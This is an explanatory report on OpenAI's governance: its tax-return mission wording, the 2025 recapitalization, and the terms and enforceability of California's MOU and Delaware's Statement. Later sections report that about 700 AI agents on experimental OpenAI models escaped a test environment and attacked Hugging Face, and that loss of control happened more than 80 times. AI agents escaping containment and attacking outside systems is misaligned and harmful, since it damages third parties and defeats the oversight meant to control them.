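The Fortune report gets two details wrong. The word "safely" first appeared in the mission statement for 2022, whereas Fortune said it had been in every earlier filing. Earlier versions did refer to "safe" AI. The nonprofit has also filed another return since the 2024 one, which Fortune described as the last in which OpenAI claimed tax-exempt status. The for-profit company never filed these returns. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity.

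The best reply to the critics is that the new mission statement has the same wording as the purpose clause OpenAI adopted in April 2020. That clause is part of the certificate, which fixes the nonprofit's legal purpose, and it does not contain "safely". For several years the tax returns had described a mission with more conditions than the certificate imposed, and the 2024 return removed the difference. An OpenAI spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, also told the Associated Press in 2024 that the mission had remained constant, but she said this before OpenAI filed the shorter version.

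The answers to the five questions support the view that the deletion altered no duty. The statement came from the nonprofit, not from the company that builds the models. On the form, the nonprofit had only to "briefly describe" its mission, which commits it to no particular act. OpenAI owed the IRS an honest description, and the IRS could penalize a knowingly false one, but nobody could sue to make OpenAI act on it. The change also did not require an amendment in Delaware. According to Schedule O, the audit committee approves the return and the other directors receive it before filing. By contrast, the change to Anthropic's public benefit that Willison noticed was in the company's certificate, so the legal text changed.

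The critics have a stronger argument if they treat the mission statement as evidence. The IRS asks for the mission as the governing body has adopted it, so the signed returns for 2022 and 2023 were evidence that OpenAI's board understood its mission to include safety and freedom from financial pressure. An attorney general who argued that AI cannot benefit humanity unless it is safe could still quote those returns, but could not quote the 2024 mission statement in the same way. The loss is small, because the attorneys general had already told the board that its mission required safe deployment.

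The return still mentions safety further down in Part III, where the description of OpenAI's work in 2024 refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity" in a sentence about setting up the Safety and Security Committee. It would therefore be wrong to report that OpenAI removed all mention of safety from the return. The wording could be a deliberate choice or left over from an earlier draft.

### How late the information arrives

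OpenAI usually files close to the extended deadline in mid-November. It filed its 2018 return on 15 November 2019, according to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* page, and its 2021 return on 15 November 2022. Altman signed the 2023 return on 13 November 2024. The outside directors' new fees therefore became public only in late 2025, after some directors had been receiving them for well over a year.

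The return reports pay and transactions for the calendar year on its cover, but the nonprofit's name and the answer about governing documents can reflect events up to the filing date. The 2024 return therefore gives the name the nonprofit adopted in October 2025 alongside pay from before the recapitalization. Directors' pay for 2025, the year the business became OpenAI Group PBC, is in the 2025 return, which the New York Times did not report on until December 2026.

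## The Delaware and California reviews of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's tax return describes the events of 28 October 2025 in one sentence about a change of name. The terms on which two states let the recapitalization go ahead are in a memorandum of understanding (MOU) with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a Statement of No Objection from Delaware's, Kathy Jennings. Both documents are conditional agreements not to oppose the deal, rather than licences, and either attorney general could have gone to court instead.

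### What each attorney general could do

Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of charities and can ask a court to stop a charity's directors from misusing its assets. Commenting on OpenAI, her spokesperson, Mat Marshall, said that state intervention at this level "does not happen often" and usually concerns the business activities of nonprofit hospitals (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

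California Attorney General Bonta relied on the state's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which gives his office primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. In the MOU, he cites two sections of the Act as covering "foreign" nonprofits, meaning those incorporated elsewhere, that do business or hold assets in California.

OpenAI had not conceded that point. In a letter of 15 May, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company's lawyers told Bonta that disputes over his authority and the choice of law were not worth arguing while the two sides were cooperating. One dispute concerned the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state of incorporation governs a corporation's dealings with its directors. If Bonta had sued, he might have spent months arguing about whether California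 law applied.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities but have no similar role over public benefit corporations. They had a say in OpenAI's business because a charity controlled it. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI's original plan to end that control would also have ended nearly all their oversight of the business.

### From the first letter to the dropped plan

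Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after reports that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company. She wrote to its lawyers that her office needed to review any such transaction before it closed, according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024). She added that the beneficiaries had an interest in charitable assets not passing into private hands "without due consideration". Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's board, answered that the nonprofit would continue to exist and would receive full value for its stake. OpenAI was also under pressure to convert, since investors could ask for their money back if it did not do so within two years, according to an earlier Axios report.

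California Attorney General Bonta's review seems to have begun earlier, in the spring of 2024, because in October 2025 he described an investigation lasting a year and a half.

OpenAI published its plan on 27 December 2024. A new public benefit corporation would run and control the business, and the nonprofit would hold shares in it and pursue charitable work in health care, education and science. Within days, Jennings told the federal court hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit that she was investigating, as Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported. Critics argued that the plan was unlawful. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025) argued that OpenAI could abandon its nonprofit purposes only under specific conditions, and that these probably did not exist.

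EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits, wanted the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to an independent nonprofit. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* describes the precedent the coalition cited, Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that started as a nonprofit and moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s. Two foundations ended up with more than $3 billion of stock. OpenAI replied in its May letter that its nonprofit was not converting into anything, and that the health care cases rested on health-facility statutes that did not apply to it.

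In April 2025 Bonta declined to join Musk's lawsuit, which kept the state's case separate from that of an OpenAI competitor. He said Musk had not shown that joining would benefit the public and seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes, according to *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control. The Delaware Department of Justice attributed the decision to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI also mentioned its discussions with them and advice from civic leaders. In the letter ten days later, OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would have sole power to appoint the new company's directors and could remove them "at any time, for any reason". That promise did not establish what the nonprofit could do about an unsafe model.

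Safety became more prominent in September, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides. The attorneys general met OpenAI's lawyers and then wrote to the board that they had "serious concerns" about the chatbot's safety, especially for children and teenagers, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. MLex (2025) quoted their demand that the industry "proactively and transparently ensure AI's safe deployment". OpenAI gave California formal notice of the recapitalization on 10 and 13 October. Bonta's office and OpenAI agreed to the MOU on 27 October, and Jennings issued her Statement the next day.

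### The advisers and the question of fair value

Jennings hired the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and the investment bank Moelis & Company to support Owen Lefkon, her director of fraud and consumer protection, in the talks. The MOU mentions Bonta's advisers without naming them.

One of Jennings's three aims was fair treatment for the nonprofit, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. Fair financial treatment was hard to determine because the right to control OpenAI had no market price. Musk's lawyer proposed letting outside investors bid for the nonprofit's stake, the NZ Herald reported, while OpenAI wanted independent financial advisers to value it. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for control. OpenAI called the offer a sham and argued in May that it was also irrelevant, because control would not change hands. The second argument was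 sound by May but would have failed in February, when OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control.

The nonprofit's proposed stake grew during the reviews. Press reports in January 2025 put it at about $30 billion, which was 19% of OpenAI's most recent valuation ($157 billion) or 9% of the one it was then seeking ($340 billion). Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged the two attorneys general to reject a later plan for a $100 billion stake. The final stake was 26%, or about $130 billion. A 26% stake would have been worth $41 billion at the first valuation and $88 billion at the second, so how much of the increase came from a larger share rather than OpenAI's growth depends on which valuation is used as the starting point.

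The nonprofit also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares, and Delaware's press release does not give Moelis's conclusion. In paragraph 22 of the MOU, Bonta relied on a representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit. Bankers use similar words to advise that a price falls within an acceptable range, without implying that it is the best price available or that the deal serves the charity's mission.

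### The MOU as a contract

The MOU has the main features of a contract. Its opening words refer to the parties' agreement, and the signatories state that they can bind their parties. OpenAI makes a series of commitments, and in return the attorney general "shall not object" to the recapitalization.

But the numbered terms also come under the heading "Representations". A representation is a statement that the other side relies on, whereas a promise commits someone to act. If OpenAI breaks a promise, California can ask a court to order OpenAI to keep it. If a representation was false, California can argue that it is no longer bound by its own side of the deal. The words "It is therefore agreed" follow the heading, so California could reasonably treat most of the terms as both promises and representations.

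The introductory paragraphs are background and create no duties. They describe OpenAI as "committed to creating jobs" and "excited" to deepen its commitment to California.

| Kind of term | Paragraphs | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Firm duties | 4, 9–11, 14, 17–21 | The OpenAI Charter, the safety committee, an extra director, reports, meetings, notice, costs, training |
| Hedged duties | 1, 12, 13, 15, 16 | Headquarters, risks to teenagers, services to the nonprofit, independent directors, governance policies |
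| Existing law | 5, 6 | The nonprofit directors' duties; its charitable purpose |
| Terms also in the PBC's certificate | 2, 3, 7, 8 | Control, mission, vetoes, the mission-only rule |
| Conditions | 22, 28 | Why, and on what basis, California does not object |
| Contract rules | 23–27 | Other cases, the court, complete terms, authority to sign, termination |

Some paragraphs belong in two rows. Paragraph 18, for example, sets a firm schedule of meetings but only vaguely defines what OpenAI must disclose at them.

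OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California is the clearest example of a hedge. The promise is "subject to" the nonprofit board's ability to advance the mission and both boards' fiduciary duties, so under paragraph 1 directors could still move the company if they concluded that their duties required it. According to Obsolete, OpenAI executives had told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave the state if it did not get its way, though Sam Altman said publicly that he had assured Bonta it would not threaten to leave if sued.

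The nonprofit's directors already had to be loyal to its mission and follow its certificate. Paragraphs 5 and 6 also make those duties terms of an agreement with California, which gives Bonta a better answer to the argument that only Delaware can police a Delaware board.

OpenAI Group PBC is not a party to the MOU. It could hardly have signed on 27 October, because Delaware did not accept its certificate until the following morning. The attorney general could have required it to sign later, but the MOU contains no such term. Renny Hwang, deputy general counsel at OpenAI OpCo, LLC, a company in the for-profit group, signed on behalf of the nonprofit.

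When a paragraph begins "The PBC will", the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation is promising that another company will do something. If the PBC failed to publish its annual report, California's contract claim would be against the Foundation. A judge could order the Foundation to use its powers over the PBC's board, but those powers are indirect. The PBC's certificate binds it directly, as do two contracts it was to make with the Foundation, one about safety approvals and the other about services.

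### The Safety and Security Committee

Under paragraph 11, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require measures to reduce risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

Like Delaware's press release, the paragraph does not specify when the committee must use this power. If a model failed every test and the SSC did nothing, its inaction would not obviously breach the MOU's terms on the committee. An attorney general could still argue that the committee's members had neglected their fiduciary duty to the mission. Not For Private Gain considers this possible in principle, for example if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

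It is also unclear whether the SSC can stop work before release. Paragraph 9 gives it oversight of "model development and deployment", which includes training and internal testing, but the strongest measure named in paragraph 11 is halting a release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on experimental models that OpenAI was still testing, so the SSC could not have used a power limited to releases in time to prevent the attack.

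The MOU also provides for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The contract is necessary because the PBC has its own board, and a committee of the nonprofit's board has no automatic authority over the PBC. Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit managed the for-profit company, so a committee of its board could direct the business.

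An approval right can be stronger than a power to halt, because the PBC cannot go ahead with a decision that needs the SSC's consent until the committee agrees. With only a power to halt, the committee must notice the problem and act in time. But the phrase "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization" limits the approval right. If the committee had previously reviewed only major model releases, OpenAI could argue that it need not seek approval for anything else. The committee's existing powers come from a board resolution of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published. California is entitled to receive the contract and any material amendments promptly, but the public is not.

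The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the PBC's. He may attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees, and the PBC must give him everything it regularly gives its directors and any additional safety and security information they get. The MOU sets no such rule for the other members, and no minimum number of them. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told CalMatters that the committee would have a "pretty active role" under the deal, but that much would depend on who joined it and their relationship to OpenAI.

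The committee's authority is fairly easy to change. The nonprofit must give California advance notice of a material change, but paragraph 11 sets no minimum notice period, and the change does not require California's consent.

### Services, directors, reports and meetings

Paragraph 13 of the MOU requires the PBC to give the nonprofit reasonable services and resources free of charge, including research, models and employees. A charity with few staff cannot supervise an AI company without access to the company's people and technology. The paragraph repeatedly qualifies the duty with "reasonable" and related words, which would normally make it easy to resist. But if the two sides disagree, the nonprofit board's decision prevails, and the services agreement cannot end without the nonprofit's written consent. On paper this is one of the strongest terms in the MOU. Its weakness is that nearly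 all the people who would decide for the nonprofit also sit on the board of the company that must provide the services.

Paragraph 14 requires that, within a year of the recapitalization, "at least one current NFP director", in addition to the SSC's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. A newcomer would count if "current" means in office at the deadline, but if it means in office when the MOU was signed, an existing director had to leave the PBC's board. Delaware's release omits the word "current" and requires two directors who do not serve on the PBC's board. OpenAI appointed a newcomer, Paul Christiano, in September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of OpenAI's first year under the agreement, accepts that he met the requirement, and a court would probably take the same practical view.

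The PBC must publish "fully public reports at least annually" that demonstrate progress toward its mission. But the paragraph sets no date for the first report, specifies no measures of progress, and does not require the PBC to describe failures or the SSC's decisions, so a purely promotional report might comply.

California gets more information in private. Members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior members of the PBC quarterly, or more often if needed. OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations and progress". The meetings let officials ask about a problem without first opening an investigation, though they have to know what to ask.

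### Notice without a veto

Under paragraph 19, the nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to:

- a change of control of the PBC;
- a change to the PBC's mission;
- an amendment that removes its sole right to appoint the PBC's directors, or materially reduces the rights of its Class N stock;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The attorney general cannot forbid any of these changes under the MOU. Notice gives him time to object privately, hire experts or ask a court for an injunction. He could not block a change without legal grounds for one.

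Paragraph 20 requires the notice to include all material facts. An incomplete notice does not count as filed, so OpenAI cannot start the notice period with a vague letter. A notice that arrives after 5 p.m. on a Friday counts as filed on the next business day. California can hire experts to review the transaction and recover its reasonable costs, but from the nonprofit rather than the PBC.

The list does not include giving up the Class N stock, even though many of the nonprofit's powers last only while it holds that stock. Paragraph 2 leaves the decision to give it up "in the control of the NFP Board". California could reasonably argue that doing so would be a change of control and so require notice, but even then the board could go ahead after 21 days.

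The nonprofit's mission has only indirect protection. Paragraph 3 says it will remain the mission "as of the Recapitalization", which may describe the mission on that date rather than promise to keep it permanently. Amending the nonprofit's certificate is not on the notice list. But the PBC's mission must be identical to the nonprofit's, so the board could not change one without the other, and changing the PBC's mission does require notice.

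### What California relied on and what it kept

Bonta's promise not to object has three conditions: the nonprofit's board had to approve the deal, OpenAI must not have left out material facts, and its circumstances must not have changed so much that its information needed updating. In paragraph 28 the attorney general adds that he is "expressly and solely relying" on what OpenAI provided, even after an investigation of a year and a half. If the information proves false, this wording makes it hard for OpenAI to claim that the state had checked it and accepted the risk.

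Reopening the deal would still be hard. Investors have since bought shares in the new company, and a judge would be reluctant to unwind their purchases. An order to correct a particular breach is more likely. Outsiders cannot tell whether the conditions were met, because much of the information OpenAI supplied is not public.

The MOU sets no fines or automatic penalties for a breach. Disputes go to the superior court in San Francisco, and both parties accept its jurisdiction, so California would not first have to argue over where to sue. Only the parties can bring a claim under the agreement, so a member of the public who notices a breach can do little more than report it to the attorney general.

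The MOU has no end date. Neither side can end it alone, but the two can agree in writing to end it, without a public hearing or a judge's approval. California elects its attorney general, so how long the agreement lasts depends on whether future officeholders are willing to keep it.

California gave up little in return and reserved its rights in other cases. It used those rights in November 2026, when Attorney General Bonta sued the Foundation and the PBC under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws over the Hugging Face attack. Those laws apply to companies directly, so he could sue the PBC even though it had not signed the MOU.

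### Delaware's Statement of No Objection

The Statement is a separate document, dated 28 October 2025 and published on the same Delaware government news site as the press release. Not For Private Gain links to it in the first footnote of its November 2025 statement and quotes the Statement's sixth paragraph in full. That paragraph contains the mission-only rule in almost the same words as paragraph 8 of the MOU.

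The two documents closely parallel each other, and an appendix to Not For Private Gain's September 2026 update matches their paragraphs. Paragraphs 2 to 5 of the MOU correspond to Delaware paragraphs 1 to 4, and paragraphs 7 to 21 correspond to Delaware paragraphs 5 to 19. The SSC's power to halt releases, for instance, is in paragraph 11 of the California document and paragraph 9 of the Delaware one. Paragraphs 1 and 6 of the MOU, on the California headquarters and charitable assets in the state, have no Delaware counterpart.

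Jennings's press release is looser than either document, as a few examples show.

| Subject | California's MOU | Delaware's press release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter | The PBC "will publish" it | The PBC will be "using the principles" in it |
| Nonprofit-only directors | The SSC's chair and one "current" director | Two directors, including the SSC's chair |
| Services to the nonprofit | What it reasonably needs, free of charge | Access to technology, support and employees |
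| Notice | 21 days, for four kinds of decision | "Advance notice of significant changes" |

Paragraph 17 of the Statement contains the 21-day rule, according to Not For Private Gain's appendix, but the release omits how much notice Delaware gets.

Judging by its title, Delaware's Statement of No Objection is an official's account of her own position, whereas California's MOU is an agreement between two parties. Anyone planning to rely on Delaware's terms would need to check who signed the Statement and whether it provides for a court or for termination. Jennings needs a contract less than Bonta does, because nobody disputes that Delaware law governs a Delaware nonprofit. She has also said, in an interview that Not For Private Gain quotes, that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

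### Whether the OpenAI Charter binds anyone

In the OpenAI Charter, OpenAI pledges to drop out of the race and help a rival if the rival's "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" gets near AGI before OpenAI does. The pledge began as a statement on a website and gained legal weight from the operating agreement of OpenAI's former for-profit LLC. In May 2025, Not For Private Gain told the attorneys general that they could enforce OpenAI's adherence to the Charter under that arrangement.

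The PBC's certificate does not contain the Charter, so the Charter's present force depends mainly on one sentence in each state's document. Under paragraph 4 of the MOU, the PBC "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". On a narrow reading, OpenAI complies by keeping the Charter online, because the main verb is "publish" and the rest of the sentence only describes the Charter.

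California could answer that the description is itself a commitment, since it states what the PBC "will use" and appears under the heading "Representations". If OpenAI ignored the principles, the statement would be untrue. Delaware's release supports this reading, because it lists "using the principles" among the commitments Jennings obtained. A lawyer in her office also called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

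However, the stronger verb may appear only in the press release. Not For Private Gain summarizes the matching paragraphs of the two documents identically, as a duty to publish the Charter. An argument that Delaware obtained more than California should quote paragraph 3 of the Statement, not the press release.

If a rival came close to AGI and OpenAI kept competing, OpenAI would have broken no term of the MOU under the narrow reading. Under the broader reading, California could sue the Foundation, but it would have to prove that the rival was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" and had come close enough to AGI. The MOU defines none of these criteria, and OpenAI would dispute that the rival met any of them. A judge would also hesitate to order a company to help a competitor based on a description in a sentence about publishing a web page.

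The mission-only rule is binding, and it offers a better way to use the Charter's pledge. If the decision to keep racing counts as a safety issue, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission when making it. The Charter is OpenAI's own account of how to carry out that mission, so an attorney general could use the pledge as evidence that the directors had ignored the mission, even though the pledge itself is not binding.

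OpenAI could also rewrite the pledge. Paragraph 4 refers to the Charter "as published" at a web address, which could mean the text of October 2025 or whatever the page contains later. Editing the Charter is not on the list of actions that require 21 days' notice.

### The critics' objections and the replies

The most common objection is that the same people sit on both boards. In October 2025 every nonprofit director except Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, also sat on the PBC's board. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025) reports that Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values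 on the business.

Weissman overlooks the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, although Altman's return within days arguably supports Weissman's point. OpenAI says the nonprofit came out of that episode stronger, with five new independent directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. The attorneys general responded to the overlap between the two boards with the rules on the SSC's chair and the second separate director, and with annual training for directors who sit on both. The training must explain that their duties "are to the mission, not to private or other interests". The PBC's chief compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers, so an officer of the business helps teach the charity's directors how to be independent of the business.

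Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Obsolete, thought the overlap was less serious than it looked, because the nonprofit's directors owe a fiduciary duty to the mission that the attorneys general can enforce. He is right about the law, but the duty would be hard to enforce because a director who favours investors will seldom say so in the minutes.

Critics also find the terms vague, and the vagueness affects how many directors count as independent. A majority of the PBC's board must be independent, but the board itself decides who qualifies ("in the determination of the PBC Board"). Obsolete counted eight directors at the time of the deal. One was Altman, an employee, and three others ran businesses that were customers of OpenAI or stood to gain from its work. Seven of the eight were independent under OpenAI's test, but only four would have been under a strict test, which is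 not a majority.

CalMatters asked OpenAI for details of the safeguards for the Foundation's independence and got no reply. Bonta said publicly that his office would be "keeping a close eye" on the company, and the regular meetings and rights to information give it some means of doing so. Vague wording can help a regulator as well as a company, because a judge could read "safety and security" broadly, but OpenAI's interpretation prevails as long as nobody sues.

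The third objection is to the removal of the profit caps, which the MOU does not mention. Altman argued in May 2025 that the caps made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". OpenAI added in its letter that many potential investors had declined because its structure did not offer ordinary shares, and that those who did invest had done so on condition that the structure change. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, replied that a cap of 100 times an investment hardly limits a company's ability to raise money. Obsolete also argued that investors had little reason to fight for the removal of caps they never expected to reach.

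Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. In 2023 the nonprofit reportedly held about 2% of the business, plus everything above the caps. If profits never reach the caps, the 26% stake agreed in October 2025 is far better. For the opposite case, Obsolete used the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions to value an OpenAI that had built AGI at $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that and the nonprofit most of the rest. Under the October 2025 agreement, ignoring the warrant and any new shares, the nonprofit and Microsoft would each hold about $8 trillion.

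The warrant would return some of the difference, but Not For Private Gain raises concerns about its effect on safety decisions. The nonprofit collects only if the share price rises tenfold in 15 years, an average of about 17% a year. The body that can halt a model's release therefore has a financial reason to allow it. The mission-only rule does not remove that incentive, because the directors could say the money would serve the mission.

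## Checking whether OpenAI kept its promises to the attorneys general

OpenAI's memorandum of understanding (MOU) with California turned a year old in October 2026, so some of its deadlines have passed. A reader can check whether OpenAI kept the agreement by making a table with one row for each promise. The columns give the promise, its deadline, the evidence that would show OpenAI kept it, whether that evidence is public, and the finding.

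One paragraph can hold several promises, and each needs its own row. Under paragraph 10 of the MOU posted by the California Attorney General, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) must stay off OpenAI Group PBC's board, may attend its meetings, and must receive its papers. Anyone with a list of both boards' members can check the first promise, but the other two leave no public evidence. If all three shared a row, OpenAI would get credit for keeping them all based on evidence for only one.

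It also helps to decide what would count as evidence before looking for it. OpenAI publishes a lot, and a reader without a set standard could accept almost any of it as a report on "progress toward its mission".

Some promises are too vague to be worth a row in the table. In paragraph 12, OpenAI promises to "continue to undertake measures" to mitigate risks to teenagers and others, and almost any measure would satisfy that. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT has done to children and adults, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Even if those states win, OpenAI could point to the protections it says it has built for children and argue that it kept the promise in paragraph 12.

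| Promise (MOU paragraph) | Deadline | Evidence that would show performance | Public? | Finding, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board (14) | 28 October 2026 | Lists of both boards | Yes | Kept, on 9 September 2026 |
| Keep the SSC's chair off the PBC's board (10) | Continuous | Lists of both boards | Yes | Kept, as of October 2026 |
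| Publish a report on progress toward the mission (17) | At least once a year | A report covering the first year | It has to be | Unconfirmed |
| Publish the OpenAI Charter (4) | Continuous | The web page, with dated archive copies | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Give 21 days' notice of four kinds of change (19) | Before the Foundation consents | The notice; Delaware's list of amendments | Notices no, amendments yes | No amendment known by September 2026; notices cannot be checked from outside |
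| Send California the contract on the SSC's approval right (9) | "Promptly" | The contract and proof of delivery | No | Cannot be checked from outside |
| Meet California's officials and keep them informed (18) | Twice a year for the nonprofit, quarterly for the PBC | Agendas and papers | No | Cannot be checked from outside |
| Train directors who sit on both boards (21) | Every year | Attendance records and course materials | No | Cannot be checked from outside |

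"Unconfirmed" leaves open whether OpenAI kept a promise. The evidence for those two promises should be on OpenAI's website, and a reader should check there and save a dated copy before writing that OpenAI kept or broke either one. Paragraph 17 gives no date for the first annual report, but the natural reading is that it was due by late October 2026. The current OpenAI Charter page proves only that OpenAI publishes the Charter today. Archived copies from October 2025 onward would show whether it ever disappeared from the site or was edited.

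The label "cannot be checked from outside" is not evidence that OpenAI broke a promise. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, knows whether the meetings took place and whether the contract arrived. A researcher could request the records under the state's Public Records Act, but the Act lets his office withhold investigative files, and he may well classify these records as investigative.

For the notice row, a public record can stand in for a private one, because two of the four kinds of change involve amending the PBC's certificate. If Delaware's filing history shows no amendment since October 2025, neither kind has taken effect. If it shows one, the reader can ask about the change made on that date.

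### Paul Christiano's appointment

OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked there, to the OpenAI Foundation's board on 9 September 2026. The appointment came seven weeks before the deadline, though the *OpenAI Report Card* puts it at about six. The appointment also satisfies the wording in the Delaware Department of Justice press release, because the other director who sits only on the nonprofit's board is Zico Kolter, chair of the Safety and Security Committee.

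The Foundation's board now has 11 members, nine of whom also sit on the board of the business. Those nine include David Vélez and Robin Vince, two finance executives who joined in July 2026. On a board of 11, Christiano and Kolter would need the support of four colleagues to win a vote.

A director without a majority can still question executives and insist that the minutes record his objections. Under the reading of California law that Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted in Elon Musk's case, a current director can also sue over a breach of a charitable trust. That gives Christiano standing to sue the Foundation, which almost nobody outside the company has.

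### Would a share sale trigger the 21-day notice?

OpenAI submitted its confidential draft registration in June 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Stan. If it goes ahead with the offering, sells new shares equal to 10% of the company after the sale, and leaves the Foundation's Class N stock unchanged, would the Foundation have to give California 21 days' notice?

The duty arises only before the Foundation consents to one of the four changes listed in paragraph 19. Submitting a draft and selling shares are not on that list, so whether the duty applies depends on what else happens alongside the sale.

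**A change of control.** The sale would dilute the Foundation's stake from 26% to 23.4%, but its control comes from its Class N stock, not the size of its stake. The MOU does not define "change of control", but nobody else would gain control in any ordinary sense of the term. The dilution would make it slightly easier to remove a director. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes the removal, holders of about 87% of the other shares would have to support it, compared with 90% now. California could argue that a long series of sales amounts to a gradual loss of control, but it would have a weak case over a single sale of this size.

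A public benefit corporation (PBC) can list its shares without changing its mission, as Anthropic did in November 2026. The case would be harder if investors wanted OpenAI to drop the mission-only rule for safety and security decisions. The Foundation would have to approve this, but paragraph 19 requires OpenAI to give notice only of a change to "the PBC mission", and OpenAI could argue that dropping the rule did not change the mission. California's best reply would be that OpenAI represents in paragraph 8 that the certificate contains the rule, so removing it would break the agreement whether or not OpenAI gave notice.

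An amendment that weakens the Class N stock is the most likely trigger for notice, because companies usually adopt a restated certificate when they go public. If OpenAI's new certificate created shares with extra votes for its chief executive, and those votes counted in electing directors, the Foundation would lose its sole right to appoint them, and OpenAI would plainly have to give notice. If the votes counted only in removing directors, notice would depend on whether they reduced the Class N stock's rights "in any material respect". California would have a good argument that they did, because others could more easily undo the Foundation's choices, even though the Foundation could still appoint whomever it liked.

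**A move out of California.** Neither listing on a stock exchange nor reincorporating in another state moves a company's headquarters. Reincorporating would replace the certificate of incorporation, though, and that might fall under the previous trigger.

A sale of new shares alone would therefore probably not require notice. Once OpenAI files publicly, a reader can check this by comparing the certificate attached to its registration statement with the one from October 2025. The articles to compare first are III (on the mission), IV (which contains the Foundation's approval rights) and V (on removing directors).

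### The subpoenas and the lawsuit

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. OpenAI has since told investigators that it lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times.

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware's Department of Justice had served one too. Serving a subpoena is not an accusation of a breach. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, supervises the Foundation's directors, so her investigation could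 extend to whether the SSC did its job.

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and then obstructed the investigation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of at least 80 incidents. According to the complaint, quoted in Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

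The caption of the California Attorney General's complaint cites two laws, neither of which concerns charities. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. The complaint's opening paragraphs make the same two kinds of claim and do not mention the MOU, charitable assets or the directors' duty to the mission. These omissions are not quite conclusive, because a plaintiff can use a breach of another law to show that a business practice was "unlawful", so charity law could still appear later as a supporting point. Confirming its absence would require searching the whole complaint for "Memorandum" and "12580", the section number where the state's charity supervision act begins.

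Still, Bonta had a signed agreement with OpenAI that dealt with safety, and he built his case on other laws. The terms of the MOU go a long way toward explaining why:

- OpenAI never promised in it to test models securely or to report incidents. The nearest terms give the SSC oversight of model development and the power to require safety measures. To prove a breach of duty, the state would have to show what the committee knew and why it did not act, and the evidence for that is in private minutes.
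- Only the Foundation is a party, whereas the Unfair Competition Law applies to the PBC directly.
- The MOU has no penalties. Under the Unfair Competition Law the state can seek $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, restitution, and any profits from the conduct.

The size of the penalties depends on how a judge counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. California courts have sometimes counted one violation for every person misled, which could make the total enormous. The state also wants an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, which probably matters more to both sides than the penalties.

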